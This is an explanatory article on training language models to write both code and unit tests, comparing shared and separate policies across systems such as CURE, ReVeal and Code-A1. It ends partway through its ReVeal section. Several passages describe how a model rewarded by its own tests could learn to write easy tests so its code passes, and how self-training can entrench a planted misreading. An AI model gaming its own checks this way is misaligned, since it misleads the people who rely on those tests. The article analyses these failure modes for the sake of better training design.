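# One Model or Two: Training Language Models to Write Code and the Tests That Judge It

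## What can be shared and what can be separated

A large language model can write a program from a description in ordinary English, and a computer can check the program by running it. In training, developers give the model a programming task, run its program against a set of tests, and adjust the model so that programs that pass become more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, and it works only as well as the tests do. Good tests are slow to write. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that even carefully curated benchmarks usually have three to five tests per problem, too few to tell a correct program from one that handles only common inputs. Since 2025, several research groups have therefore trained language models to write the tests as well.

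The coder writes a candidate solution to a task, and the tester writes unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the output a correct program should return. Developers can train one language model to play both roles, with a different prompt for each, or train two models. A model being trained is called a policy, and its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, determine how likely each possible output is. A shared policy uses one set of weights for both roles, while separate policies use two sets, each updated only on its own role's outputs.

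### One task and its table of passes and failures

A task from the case study by Wang and colleagues illustrates both roles. The program receives a list of integers and a target, and must return every triple from the list that adds up to the target, without duplicates. The coder's program sorts the list, fixes one number, and moves two pointers inward through the rest. When it finds a match, it records the triple and moves on without checking whether the next numbers are the same as the last ones.

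In one test, the target is 0 and the input is `[-1, 0, 1, 2, -1, -4]`, and the program correctly returns the triples `[-1, -1, 2]` and `[-1, 0, 1]`. In a second test, with the same target and the input `[-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]`, it returns the triple `[-2, 1, 1]` twice instead of once. The second test exposes the bug, which the dataset's eight human-written tests for this task all miss.

Suppose we add two more programs, one correct and one that stops at the first triple it finds, and two more tests. One test is trivial (an empty list should give an empty list), and the other wrongly requires the repeated triple for the list of repeated 1s. Running every program against every test gives this table, which shows the information available for training.

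| Program | Mixed list | Repeated 1s | Empty list | Repeated 1s, wrong answer | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 |
| Repeats triples | pass | fail | pass | pass | 3 |
| Stops at first triple | fail | pass | pass | fail | 2 |

Real systems use larger versions of the same grid. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) draws 16 programs and 32 tests per task at each training step, then keeps 16 of the tests.

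By number of passes, the buggy program ties with the correct one. Without the good test on repeated 1s, it would win. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, work out when counting passes is safe. Let α be the chance that a generated test rejects a correct program, and δ the chance that it accepts the correct program and rejects a given wrong one, taking the wrong program that is hardest to catch. With N programs and K tests, the probability of selecting a wrong program is at most

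$$(N-1)\,\exp\left(-\frac{K(\delta-\alpha)^2}{2}\right)$$

provided that δ exceeds α. With 16 programs and a margin of 0.3, the bound is about 17% for 100 tests and about 0.2% for 200. In the small table both α and δ are one in four, so the margin is zero and the guarantee disappears. The proof also assumes that the tests are independent draws, so it gives no comfort where a tester makes the same mistake again and again.

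### From test results to training

Most coder-tester systems turn such a table into training with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model produces several outputs for the same prompt, each output receives a reward, and the method compares each reward with the group's average. Output *i*, with reward *r*, gets an "advantage" of

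$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. In practice, it also limits the size of each step and usually penalises drift from the starting model. PPO, an older method, needs a second network of comparable size to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory.

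If the three programs in the table form one group and the reward is the fraction of the four tests passed, the rewards are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, and the advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. Training would then push towards the buggy program as strongly as towards the correct one. If only the first two tests count, both of which are right, the rewards become 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the advantages become +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and training favours only the correct program. If every program in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) starts with four programs per problem and draws up to eight until the rewards differ.

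The tester is trained with the same arithmetic, using a group of tests in place of a group of programs, but its reward is harder to choose. If the reward is the share of programs that pass a test, the empty-list test scores highest, with three out of three. Nunez and Najafirad call this failure permissiveness collapse. Rewarding the share of programs that fail instead puts the wrong test first, with two out of three. Neither rule can work without ground truth, meaning human-written tests or a reference solution from outside the two roles, to establish which programs or tests are right.

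### Five meanings of "separate"

A claim that two models beat one, or the reverse, can rest on a change in any of five things.

The most literal thing the coder and the tester can share is their weights. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish shared from separate policies by which outputs each policy learns from. A shared policy pools the sampled outputs of both roles and takes one joint update. Separate policies start from the same base model, but each learns only from its own role's outputs. An intermediate option uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. Batjargal and Tomuro's adapter, for example, has 29.9 million parameters on a model of 3.1 billion. Each role could have its own adapter on the same frozen base. *LRAgent* (2026) describes separate adapters as a common way to give language-model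 agents specialised roles, so "separate models" may have nearly all their weights in common. Batjargal and Tomuro, who trained a single adapter both to write code and to judge and repair it, knew of no earlier test of the two-adapter design for code generation.

Whether the tester sees the candidate program is a separate choice from whether the coder and tester share weights. A white-box tester has the program in its prompt and can aim at that program's mistakes, such as the missing check for repeated numbers. A black-box tester has only the task description, so its tests are more generic, but one batch can be used for every candidate. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts this reuse as an advantage, and its system, CURE, combines shared weights with a black-box tester. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines shared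 weights with a white-box tester. *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) uses separate weights and a black-box tester, while Code-A1 uses separate weights and a white-box tester. All four combinations therefore exist, and some comparisons, such as CURE with Code-A1, vary both the sharing of weights and what the tester sees.

Even these labels can be misleading. Code-A1's tester reads the candidate code during training, but gets only the task description when its developers measure how well it picks the best of 16 programs. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan et al., 2026) recommends recording separately what information a system uses in training, generation and evaluation.

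A single model can be trained with a different reward for each role. Xu and colleagues' shared policy gets one reward for programs that pass the dataset's tests and another for tests that expose wrong programs. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a single policy plants bugs in a codebase and also repairs them, with a separate reward for each job. Models with separate weights can also share part of their reward. In Stronger-MAS, each role's reward is the sum of a team score and a score for its own work. Code-A1 is the furthest from this, with opposing rewards: the coder's reward rises when it passes tests, and the tester's rises when the coder fails them.

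The two models in a published pair rarely start from different checkpoints (the saved weights from which training begins). Lee and colleagues start both of their models from Qwen3-4B. Code-A1 starts both of its models from the same Qwen2.5-Coder checkpoint, although the tester first gets a round of supervised training to learn the test format.

The remaining things to separate are model family and training data. Two models from different developers, trained on different text, seem most likely to avoid shared blind spots, which are errors that the coder and tester both make. None of the systems in the table below trains such a pair. Liang and colleagues add that sharing a model and sharing context can each correlate errors, and that a checker with an independent source of information adds new evidence even when it runs on the same model.

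| System | Weights | What the tester reads | What scores the coder | What checks the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, Wang and colleagues | shared | task | dataset tests | programs sorted by dataset tests |
| CoVer, Nunez and Najafirad | shared | task | dataset tests | programs graded by dataset tests |
| ReVeal, Jin and colleagues | shared | task and code | dataset tests | reference solution |
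| TCS, Xu and colleagues | shared | task and code | dataset tests | reference solution |
| Stronger-MAS, Zhao and colleagues | both versions | task, then also the previous turn's code | dataset tests | reference solution |
| UTRL, Lee and colleagues | separate | task | the tester's tests | reference solution |
| Code-A1, Wang and colleagues | separate | task and code | the tester's tests | reference solution |

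The three systems with separate weights all separate the rewards at least in part, and two of them show the tester some code. But in each system, both models start as copies of the same model and are then trained separately.

### What each side has going for it

One appealing argument for sharing a model is that learning to write tests should also help it write better programs, because writing a test that breaks a program requires working out what the task demands and where programs tend to go wrong. Xu and colleagues have some evidence for this. On TACO, a set of competitive programming problems, their smaller model solved 5.63% of problems at the first attempt before training and 12.31% after learning both roles. Much of that gain could come from the practice at coding, but they also report an improvement over reinforcement learning on code alone. *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (2026)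 reports a similar transfer from judging programs to writing them. The transfer appeared under GRPO, while supervised training on judgments improved judging without a comparable gain in writing, and the reason is only partly understood. The other argument is that a second model takes much more memory, since full reinforcement learning has to hold gradients and optimiser state for every weight. Adapters weaken this argument a good deal. The training system in *Miles v0.1* (2026) can train several at once beside a single copy of the base model, though that feature is still experimental.

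The simplest argument for separate models is specialisation. Writing a program and choosing an input that exposes bugs are different jobs, and when both depend on the same weights, an update that improves one may damage the other (role interference). Zhao and colleagues treat this as a trade-off, because a model trained only on its own role's data cannot learn from the other role's. The second argument is that a shared policy may learn to write easy tests so that its own code passes (self-collusion). Wang and colleagues give this as the main reason Code-A1 uses two models. They argue that with a single policy, the tester has to work without seeing the code, so it cannot write tests that target that code.

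### What ground truth changes

The strength of the marking argument depends on where the coder's reward comes from. In CURE, CoVer, ReVeal and TCS, the dataset's tests score the coder. An easy test from the tester doesn't raise the coder's reward, even if the two share all their weights, so there is no such incentive for splitting the model to remove. In UTRL and Code-A1, generated tests score the coder, so a single policy in both roles would be rewarded for writing easy tests.

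A reference solution closes only part of this gap. In the four-test example, it rules out the incorrect test, because the correct program fails it. It also accepts the empty-list test, which is correct but catches no wrong programs. Keeping tests hard requires something else, such as a reward for catching wrong programs.

Ground truth can also miss bugs, as the eight human-written tests that passed a buggy program show. Reliance on it is easy to overlook. CURE's developers accurately describe it as training without ground-truth code, but Liang and colleagues point out that it still relies on ground-truth tests. Wang and colleagues list Code-A1's need for reference solutions among its limitations. All seven systems in the table use some outside reference, so comparing them reveals little about a coder and tester that train each other without one. In that setting, training would depend only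 on agreement between the two, which Liang and colleagues warn can preserve a shared misunderstanding.

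## CURE: one model trained in both roles

CURE is the simplest case of a shared policy, with a black-box tester and the dataset's own tests as ground truth. Wang and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2025 and released models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters as ReasonFlux-Coder.

For each task, the model writes 16 programs under one prompt and 16 tests under another. The test prompt asks for a single new example with an input, the correct output and an explanation, and advises the model to pick an input it can reliably work through by hand. Writing such a test is often easier than solving the task, because the model can work out the answer for a list of four numbers without finding an algorithm that can handle a million. CURE runs every program against every generated test and every dataset test, then updates the weights first on the programs and then on the tests. The 7B and 14B models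 started from Qwen2.5-Instruct and trained for 350 steps on about 4,500 of the easier problems in CodeContests, a collection of competition problems.

### Why a tester can be wrong most of the time

After training, the model can check its own work by writing 16 programs and 16 tests and submitting the program that passes the most tests, a procedure called best-of-16. Xu and colleagues' bound gives one condition for trusting the number of tests passed, and Wang and colleagues derive a less demanding one.

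Take one correct program and one wrong one, and run both on a generated test. With probability $p_u$ the test is correct. The correct program then passes, and the wrong program also passes with probability $p_{01}$, so the correct one gains a point on its rival with probability $1-p_{01}$. With probability $1-p_u$ the test's expected output is wrong. The analysis assumes that a correct program always fails such a test, while a wrong program passes it with probability $p_{00}$ and gains a point. (The first digit in each subscript is 0 because the program is wrong. The second is 1 for a correct test and 0 for a wrong one.) In all other cases the two programs tie, so the correct program's average lead per test is

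$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)p_{00}$$

If μ is above zero, the expected lead grows with every extra test, and the chance that the correct program outscores the wrong one approaches 1. With *m* tests, that chance is at least

$$1-e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$$

The guarantee is loose. For a μ of 0.4, the correct program's guaranteed chance of winning is only 27% with 16 tests and 86% with 100. If μ is below zero, extra tests make the wrong program more likely to win.

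The formula shows how a poor tester can still be useful. When a test's expected output is wrong, usually no program produces it, so every program fails the test and the ranking stays the same. After 100 steps of training the 14B model, wrong programs passed 36.5% of correct tests and 9.1% of wrong ones. At those rates, μ is positive if more than about one test in eight is correct.

Tasks with yes-or-no answers need a much larger share of correct tests, because a wrong test expects exactly the answer that a mistaken program gives. If wrong programs err equally often on the inputs of correct and wrong tests, $p_{00}$ equals $1-p_{01}$, and μ becomes $(2p_u-1)(1-p_{01})$. More than half of the tests must therefore be correct for μ to be positive.

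Wang and colleagues also list ambiguous task descriptions among the cases where counting passes can fail. Ambiguity is a particular worry for a shared policy because if the model misreads a task the same way in both roles, its wrong tests will match its wrong programs. On that task $p_{00}$ is high and μ may be negative, even if the average over all tasks looks good.

### Scoring a single test

To train the tester, CURE estimates μ for each test from the table of passes and failures. Suppose that *W* of the sampled programs are wrong, meaning that they fail at least one dataset test, and that *w* of those wrong programs pass the generated test. Let *a* be 1 if every correct program passes the test, and 0 otherwise. The test's reward is

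$$R = aW - w$$

A test that accepts all the correct programs therefore earns a point for each wrong program it catches. A test that rejects even one correct program loses a point for each wrong program that passes. (In the published formula, the check on correct programs runs over all the programs, which would make it zero whenever one of them is wrong. The accompanying explanation gives the rule used here.)

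With two correct and two wrong programs, the rewards work out as follows.

| Test | Correct 1 | Correct 2 | Wrong 1 | Wrong 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: catches both bugs | pass | pass | fail | fail | +2 |
| B: too easy | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0 |
| C: misleading | fail | pass | pass | pass | −2 |
| D: impossible to pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 |

If these four tests form a group, their advantages are +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. The update makes tests like A more likely and tests like C less likely. Test D is incorrect, but it doesn't change the ranking of the programs, so it scores the same as the easy test. In the earlier example of triples that add up to a target, this rule gives +1 to both useful tests, 0 to the empty list and −1 to the test with the wrong answer. It therefore ranks the useful tests first, whereas the simpler rules put the empty list or the wrong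 test first.

The reward works only when the coder produces both correct and incorrect programs. If all 16 are correct, every test earns 0. If none are correct, any test that every program fails earns the highest score, even if the test is nonsensical.

Mistakes in the dataset also affect CURE's rewards. Suppose the dataset's tests miss the program that repeats triples, as the eight human-written tests did, but catch the one that stops at the first triple. CURE would then count the repeating program as correct. The good test on repeated 1s rejects that program and passes the other wrong one, so its reward would be −1, while the test with the wrong answer would get 0. Training would favour the wrong test over the one that exposes a bug the dataset missed.

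### Where ground truth comes in

The coder's reward is the number of dataset tests its program passes, so the tester cannot inflate it. Training does not push the tester toward easy tests either, because they bring it no reward.

CURE trains "without ground-truth code" only in the sense that it needs no reference solutions, unlike some earlier methods for training testers. Instead, it uses the coder's own programs and labels them right or wrong by running the dataset's tests. This helps because reference solutions are hard to collect, but CURE still can't train on a task that lacks trusted tests.

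Sol-Ver, a slightly older system, also works without trusted tests. In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had one model, Llama 3.1 8B, invent about 103,000 problems and write programs and tests for them. If at least one program passes all the generated tests for a problem, Sol-Ver treats that program and the tests as correct. The model trains first on these pairs, then on comparisons between them and rejected alternatives, such as programs that failed the same tests. Lin and colleagues ran this cycle three times.

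Both skills improved. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 18.2% to 27.2%, and the accuracy of the tests' expected outputs rose from 20.1% to 41.5%. In one test, the task was to find the number of whole minutes in 3,781 seconds. The model's expected answer was 3 after the first round, 61 after the second and 63, which is correct, after the third. But the tests did not catch many more bugs. The share of known wrong programs that passed them fell only from 20.8% to 18.6%.

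That pattern makes sense if agreement is the only standard, because easy tests are the easiest to agree on. Lin and colleagues noticed that if every test expects the answer True, a program that always returns True will pass, so they chose tests that had varied outputs and exercised more of the program's branches. They also required programs to pass every test, although only 45% of problems in the first round produced an agreed pair. Accepting programs that passed only some of the tests doubled the training data but lowered the score on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, from 40.8% to 36.0%. These safeguards help against easy tests, but none would catch the error if the model misread a problem the same way in both roles.

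### What training both roles achieved

CURE raised test accuracy by 37.8 percentage points, first-attempt code accuracy by 5.3 and best-of-16 accuracy by 9.0, averaged over five benchmarks and the 7B and 14B models. The table gives the averages for each of these models and for the 4B version, trained from Qwen3-4B, which reasons at length before answering.

| Model | Test accuracy | Code, first attempt | Code, best of 16 |
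|---|---|---|---|
| 7B before | 27.3 | 30.2 | 36.5 |
| 7B after | 60.0 | 34.5 | 45.8 |
| 14B before | 40.2 | 35.8 | 45.2 |
| 14B after | 82.9 | 42.1 | 53.8 |
| 4B before | 52.4 | 63.4 | 69.0 |
| 4B after | 78.5 | 64.9 | 70.8 |

Better formatting explains little of the rise in accuracy, which was far larger than the share of tests that were unreadable before training (9% for the 7B model and 1% for the 14B model).

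Test accuracy rose sharply, but the choice of programs improved much less. For the 14B model, picking the best of 16 programs added 9.4 points to first-attempt accuracy before training and 11.7 after, although test accuracy had doubled. The benefit barely changed for the 4B model, from 5.6 to 5.9 points, and grew a lot only for the 7B model, from 6.3 to 11.3. The formula for μ suggests that this is because many of the wrong tests were already harmless. Replacing them with correct tests helps only if the new tests catch wrong programs, and they fail to do so more than a third of the time.

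Wang and colleagues also changed parts of the method, trained the 14B model for 100 steps with each change, and compared the results on LiveBench, another of the five benchmarks. Training only the coder didn't produce accurate tests, so the model gained less from using its tests to choose among its own programs. Another run gave a test a reward of 1 if all the correct programs passed it and 0 otherwise. With this simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of wrong ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% for CURE. If 70% of the tests were correct under both rewards, CURE's lower rates would raise μ from 0.36 to 0.42, and the same guarantee would need about a quarter fewer tests.

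These experiments are good evidence for training the tester and rewarding it for catching bugs, but they don't show that the tester should share the coder's weights.

### The missing two-model run

To test that, Wang and colleagues would have needed to run a second version of CURE with two copies of the starting model, one updated only on programs and the other only on tests. This would have been a small change, since CURE already makes the two updates separately, but they didn't report such a run.

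The coder-only run is already half of a two-model setup. The dataset's tests alone determine the coder's reward, so a coder with its own weights would receive exactly the same training. Wang and colleagues report that full CURE did better, which they attribute to the coder-only model writing poor tests. A separate tester could fix that without shared weights. The useful comparison is between a CURE-trained model and a coder-only model paired with a tester trained on that model's programs.

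A later paper, *MAS-OPD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to comparing one model with two. It retrained CURE on two small Qwen3 models and compared it with a pair of agents that had separate weights and were trained with GRPO. With 1.7 billion parameters, CURE solved 17.0% of LiveCodeBench problems and the separate pair solved 22.6%. An untrained pair also beat CURE, solving 20.7%. With 4 billion parameters, CURE solved 27.1% and the separate pair 28.2%, a difference within the variation between training runs. Results on two other benchmarks followed the same pattern.

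Perhaps a very small model lacks the capacity for both roles, while a larger one has enough. But the separate agents also had different rewards and could revise their answers when they disagreed, so the difference may not come from sharing weights. The Code-A1 and Stronger-MAS papers report their own comparisons with CURE.

*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by CURE's lead author and several of the same colleagues, uses two models for its coding experiments. A 7B model writes code and a 14B model writes tests, whose verdicts count towards the coder's reward. Training the tester alongside the coder, instead of leaving it fixed, raised test accuracy on LiveBench from 27.8% to 73.3% but code accuracy only from 38.8% to 40.0%. On the other two benchmarks, code accuracy rose by less than a point. Both versions use two models, so the comparison measures the effect of training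 the tester, not of separating it from the coder. The trained tester may also be ReasonFlux-Coder-14B, which was trained in both roles, because their accuracies match to the decimal on all three benchmarks. If so, the two roles were not fully separated.

### Lending the tester to another coder

Although CURE trains one model, that model can also write tests for a different coder. Wang and colleagues used ReasonFlux-Coder-4B to write tests for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two small OpenAI models, and compared this with having each model write its own tests. These are the averages over the five benchmarks.

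| Coder | First attempt | Best of 16, own tests | Best of 16, 4B model's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3 | 48.3 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59.2 | 64.4 | 66.2 |

The outside tester added 5.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 1.8 for GPT-4.1-mini. It also cut the average cost of calls to OpenAI's models by roughly half for GPT-4o-mini and two thirds for GPT-4.1-mini, though those figures appear to leave out the cost of running the 4B model.

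Either the 4B model's independence or its skill at writing tests could explain the gains. It comes from a different developer than the GPT models, so it may well make different mistakes. But it had also been trained specifically to write tests, and the GPT models had not had CURE's training. The result therefore doesn't establish that a coder needs an independent tester.

Two details suggest that skill explains the gain. First, ReasonFlux-Coder-4B was also a better tester than Qwen3-4B, the model it was trained from. Because the two are so closely related, independence is unlikely to explain that difference. Second, the gain was smaller with the stronger GPT model, as expected if that model was already better at testing its own code. Neither detail rules out a benefit from independence. Measuring that benefit would require comparing how many bugs are caught by two equally accurate testers,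 one related to the coder and one not.

In another experiment, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained for 150 steps with rewards based on the 4B model's tests, and improved about as much as it did with the dataset's tests. This is a more demanding use of a tester, because training can reward the coder for exploiting gaps in the generated tests. The tester's weights stayed fixed, however, so it couldn't learn to write easier tests for the coder. It had also learned from dataset tests earlier, so the run still depended indirectly on ground truth.

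### A tester that cannot see the code

CURE's tester never reads the programs it judges, and this may hurt its results more than sharing weights between the two roles does. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, retrained CURE on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and describe a problem it failed to solve. Given the positions of lanterns along a street, the program must find the smallest radius of light that leaves no part dark. CURE's programs often checked the gaps between lanterns and the distance from the last lantern to the far end, but omitted the stretch before the first lantern. On a street of length 10 with lanterns at 8 and 9, such a program answers 1 when the correct answer is 8. A white-box tester, which reads the program, can detect the omission and write a test with all the lanterns at the far end.

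FixAudit, Tang and colleagues' own system, also uses one shared model for both roles, but its tester reads the current program and its coder repairs that program instead of starting again. It solved 34.7% of problems on average over four benchmarks, against 23.1% for CURE with the same number of model calls. That comparison overstates the benefit of letting the tester read the code, because FixAudit also has the repair step and an extra round of supervised training with a larger model as teacher. When Tang and colleagues hid the code from the tester and kept everything else the same, the average fell to 30.0%. The loss was 6.7 points on CodeContests but less than one point on LiveCodeBench. Both versions use a single set of weights for the coder and tester, so the improvement from letting the tester read the code didn't require a second model.

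## ReVeal: one model that tests the code it has just written

In ReVeal, a single model writes a program, writes tests for it, reads the results and revises the program, all within one attempt at a task. When it writes the tests, it can see the reasoning behind the program as well as the program itself. Code-A1 warns that a model that tests its own code this way will learn to write easy tests. Jin and colleagues, who presented ReVeal at ICLR 2026, chose a single model because it is simpler and cheaper than two, and because they expected each skill to help the other.

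### One attempt, step by step

In each round of an attempt, the model writes a program, considers how the program might fail, and writes tests. A Python interpreter runs the program on the test inputs and adds the actual outputs and a verdict on each test to the text. The model can see these results when it begins the next round. The attempt ends when the program passes its tests or the rounds run out.

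In one published example, the task is to match soldiers with vests that fit. In one test, the third soldier should have received vest 2, but the program assigned vest 1, which should have gone to the first soldier. The model rewrote the program to keep a list of used vests, and the test passed. This test was the worked example from the task description, not one the model had invented. Under ReVeal's prompt, the model must copy any such examples and add a few tests of its own when necessary.

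During training, ReVeal first runs every new test on a reference solution, and if the reference solution fails, the model sees the test marked as wrong. In ordinary use there is no reference solution, so a failure caused by a wrong test looks the same as one caused by a bug in the program.

### How each turn earns its reward

Jin and colleagues divide a round into a code turn and a test turn, and calculate three rewards.

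- The outcome reward depends on the final program. It is five times the share of the dataset's tests that the program passes, plus 1 if the whole attempt follows the required format or minus 1 if it does not.
- The code reward for the first program is also five times the share of dataset tests passed. For each later program it is the change in that figure since the previous one, so a revision that makes things worse earns a negative reward.
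- The test reward is the share of the turn's tests that the reference solution passes.

Write $o$ for the outcome reward, $c_j$ for the code reward in round $j$ and $v_j$ for the test reward in that round. The totals are

$$\text{code turn } j:\; o + c_j \qquad\qquad \text{test turn } j:\; o + v_j + c_{j+1}$$

A test turn therefore also gets credit when the next program improves. Suppose the first program passes 40% of the dataset's tests, and three of the model's four tests are correct. Suppose the second program then passes all the dataset's tests, and the model follows it with four correct tests.

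| Turn | Outcome | Own reward | Next program's improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 6 | 2 | | 8 |
| First tests | 6 | 0.75 | 3 | 9.75 |
| Second program | 6 | 3 | | 9 |
| Second tests | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

ReVeal trains with a variant of PPO, so each update favours text that earns more than PPO's second network predicted.

### What stops the model from gaming its own tests

ReVeal does not reward the model merely because its program and test agree. If the model misreads a task, it may write a wrong program and a wrong test that the program passes. The reference solution fails that test, so the test earns no reward, and the program still scores poorly on the dataset's tests.

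A different kind of self-training experiment shows how much an outside reference can matter. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) fine-tuned a 4B model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". The model then invented small tasks and trained on whichever of its answers matched an answer key. When the key came from running the model's own programs, it matched the misreading on all 431 checkable tasks in the first round of one run. After three rounds, the model was right at most 3% of the time on questions where the two readings differ. When the key came from programs by the original model, which didn't have the planted error, the trained model was right 23% to 58% of the time on those questions.

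A correct answer key did much less to fix a second planted error, which the model made on nearly every attempt, because there were almost no right answers to reward. ReVeal's reference solution probably has the same limit. If the model misreads some point in a task every time, all its tests of that point are wrong, so training has no correct test to reward.

ReVeal's credit assignment closes other loopholes. In ordinary PPO, the reward for a set of tests would also reinforce the program written before them, even if that program was wrong. ReVeal applies the test reward only to the test turn. It passes credit for an improved program back to the preceding tests but not to the preceding program, so the model earns no extra reward by writing a poor first draft and then fixing it.

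ReVeal penalizes easy tests only indirectly. If the first four tests in the worked example had been correct but trivial, the program would have passed them, the attempt would have ended with an outcome reward of 3, and the test turn would have earned 4 instead of 9.75. But when the first program is already right, or the model can't fix it, easy tests lose no reward, while hard ones risk a mistake in an expected output, which lowers the test reward. This matters because Wang and colleagues found in Code-A1 that even a separate tester ended up writing trivial tests when they rewarded it only for correct ones.

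### What extra rounds add

Jin and colleagues started from DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained it on 11,151 competition problems from TACO, with at most three rounds per attempt, then tested it on two benchmarks with up to 25 rounds. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.1 | 18.5 |
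| Trained on code alone | 32.8 | 21.0 |
| ReVeal, 1 round | 34.8 | 22.3 |
| ReVeal, 8 rounds | 37.7 | 30.4 |
| ReVeal, 25 rounds | 38.7 | 33.6 |

Over 25 rounds, the model fixed 7.5% of its initially wrong programs on LiveCodeBench and 15.7% on CodeContests, and broke none of the correct ones. Those rounds take far more computation than a single attempt, but the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. When Jin and colleagues ran the model trained only on code through the same loop, it solved 33.4% of LiveCodeBench problems after one round and 33.0% after eight.

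### Removing the reward for tests

The next comparison varies the rewards during training.

| Rewards used | LiveCodeBench, 1 round | LiveCodeBench, 8 rounds | CodeContests, 1 round | CodeContests, 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 32.7 | 36.1 | 20.0 | 27.4 |
| Outcome and test | 32.3 | 36.8 | 17.3 | 27.8 |
| Outcome and code | 30.7 | 38.0 | 17.2 | 28.2 |
| All three | 34.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 30.4 |

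Without the test reward, the full system scored 0.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench after eight rounds, a difference that could easily be noise. In a similar comparison with another starting model, scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3 over eight repetitions. On CodeContests, the system scored 2.2 points lower without the test reward.

Oddly, the test reward seems to have helped the first program more than the revisions. On CodeContests, the full system's first programs scored 5.1 points higher than they did without the test reward, but the full system gained less over the next seven rounds (8.1 points against 11.0). Practice at writing correct tests may have carried over to writing code, as Jin and colleagues hoped. But adding the test reward to a version trained only on the outcome reward made first programs worse on both benchmarks, so the 5.1-point difference is weak evidence that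 it did.

None of these runs removes every incentive to test well. Even without the test reward, a test turn still receives the outcome reward and credit for the next program's improvement. The clearest benefit of using the code and test rewards together was safer revision. With the outcome reward alone, eight rounds of revision broke 1.3% of correct programs on LiveCodeBench and 2.4% on CodeContests, while the full system broke none. Jin and colleagues don't report this figure for the two intermediate versions, so either reward could be responsible.

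### Correct tests and useful tests

Jin and colleagues measured the tests separately from the final code and found that the share of correct tests rose from about 50% early in training to nearly 88%. At 88%, if errors were spread evenly, almost half of all sets of five tests would contain a wrong one. Since the model broke no correct programs, probably either its wrong tests are mostly for problems it can't solve anyway, or it sometimes identifies a test as wrong and leaves the program unchanged.

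The accuracy of the tests is a poor measure of whether they are easy. The model can safely earn the full test reward by copying the examples from the task description, and Jin and colleagues don't report how many tests it copied and how many it invented. They also don't give a mutation score or the share of wrong programs that pass every test.

ReVeal reports that when the tests were correct, the verdict on the program was right more than 85% of the time. How impressive this is depends on what share of the programs were correct. If a third were, the tests must have caught at least three quarters of the wrong ones, but if 85% were, tests that caught nothing would have scored about the same.

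Revision improves the code, so at least some of the tests expose bugs, but those could be the tests copied from the worked examples in the task. A smaller experiment makes this more plausible. Jin and colleagues trained a 4B model with only one round per attempt, so during training it never revised code after testing it and had no incentive to write tests that expose bugs. Giving it eight rounds still raised its LiveCodeBench score from 37.3% to 41.7%, a slightly larger gain than for the version trained on three rounds. Running ReVeal on tasks without worked examples would show how much the tests it invents contribute.

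Developers can reward useful tests more directly. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained a tester for bug repairs in real software projects. A test earns a positive reward only if it fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference repair. That reward is between 0.2 and 1, before an adjustment for length, depending on how well the test separates correct from incorrect repairs produced in other attempts. A test that accepts every repair earns at most 0.2.

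Test quality made a large difference. With an untrained tester, the share of bugs fixed by an untrained repair model fell from 61.2% to 57.3%, but with the trained tester it rose to 64.1%. ExecCritic trains its tester and repair model separately, but a single model that does both jobs could use the same kind of reward.

### The comparisons ReVeal leaves out

ReVeal shows that a shared policy can learn to write mostly correct tests while seeing all of its own code, when outside references score both the code and the tests. Because the policy's own tests never score its code, ReVeal doesn't show whether the warning about self-collusion is correct.

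It also doesn't show whether seeing the code helps, because Jin and colleagues report no version in which the model writes its tests without seeing it. Seeing the code may hurt models that haven't had this training. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected wrong programs and asked five existing models to write tests for the same tasks. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) also found that models given buggy code wrote more tests that treated the buggy behaviour as correct than tests that exposed the bug.

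ReVeal's training penalises a test that expects a bug's wrong output, because the reference solution fails it. The training does less to stop the model from choosing inputs that its program already handles. FixAudit's results suggest that a trained shared policy can still benefit from seeing the code, but ReVeal provides no evidence on whether its model does.

Nor is there a control with two trained models. The closest experiment pairs ReVeal with its untrained starting model, here on LiveCodeBench.

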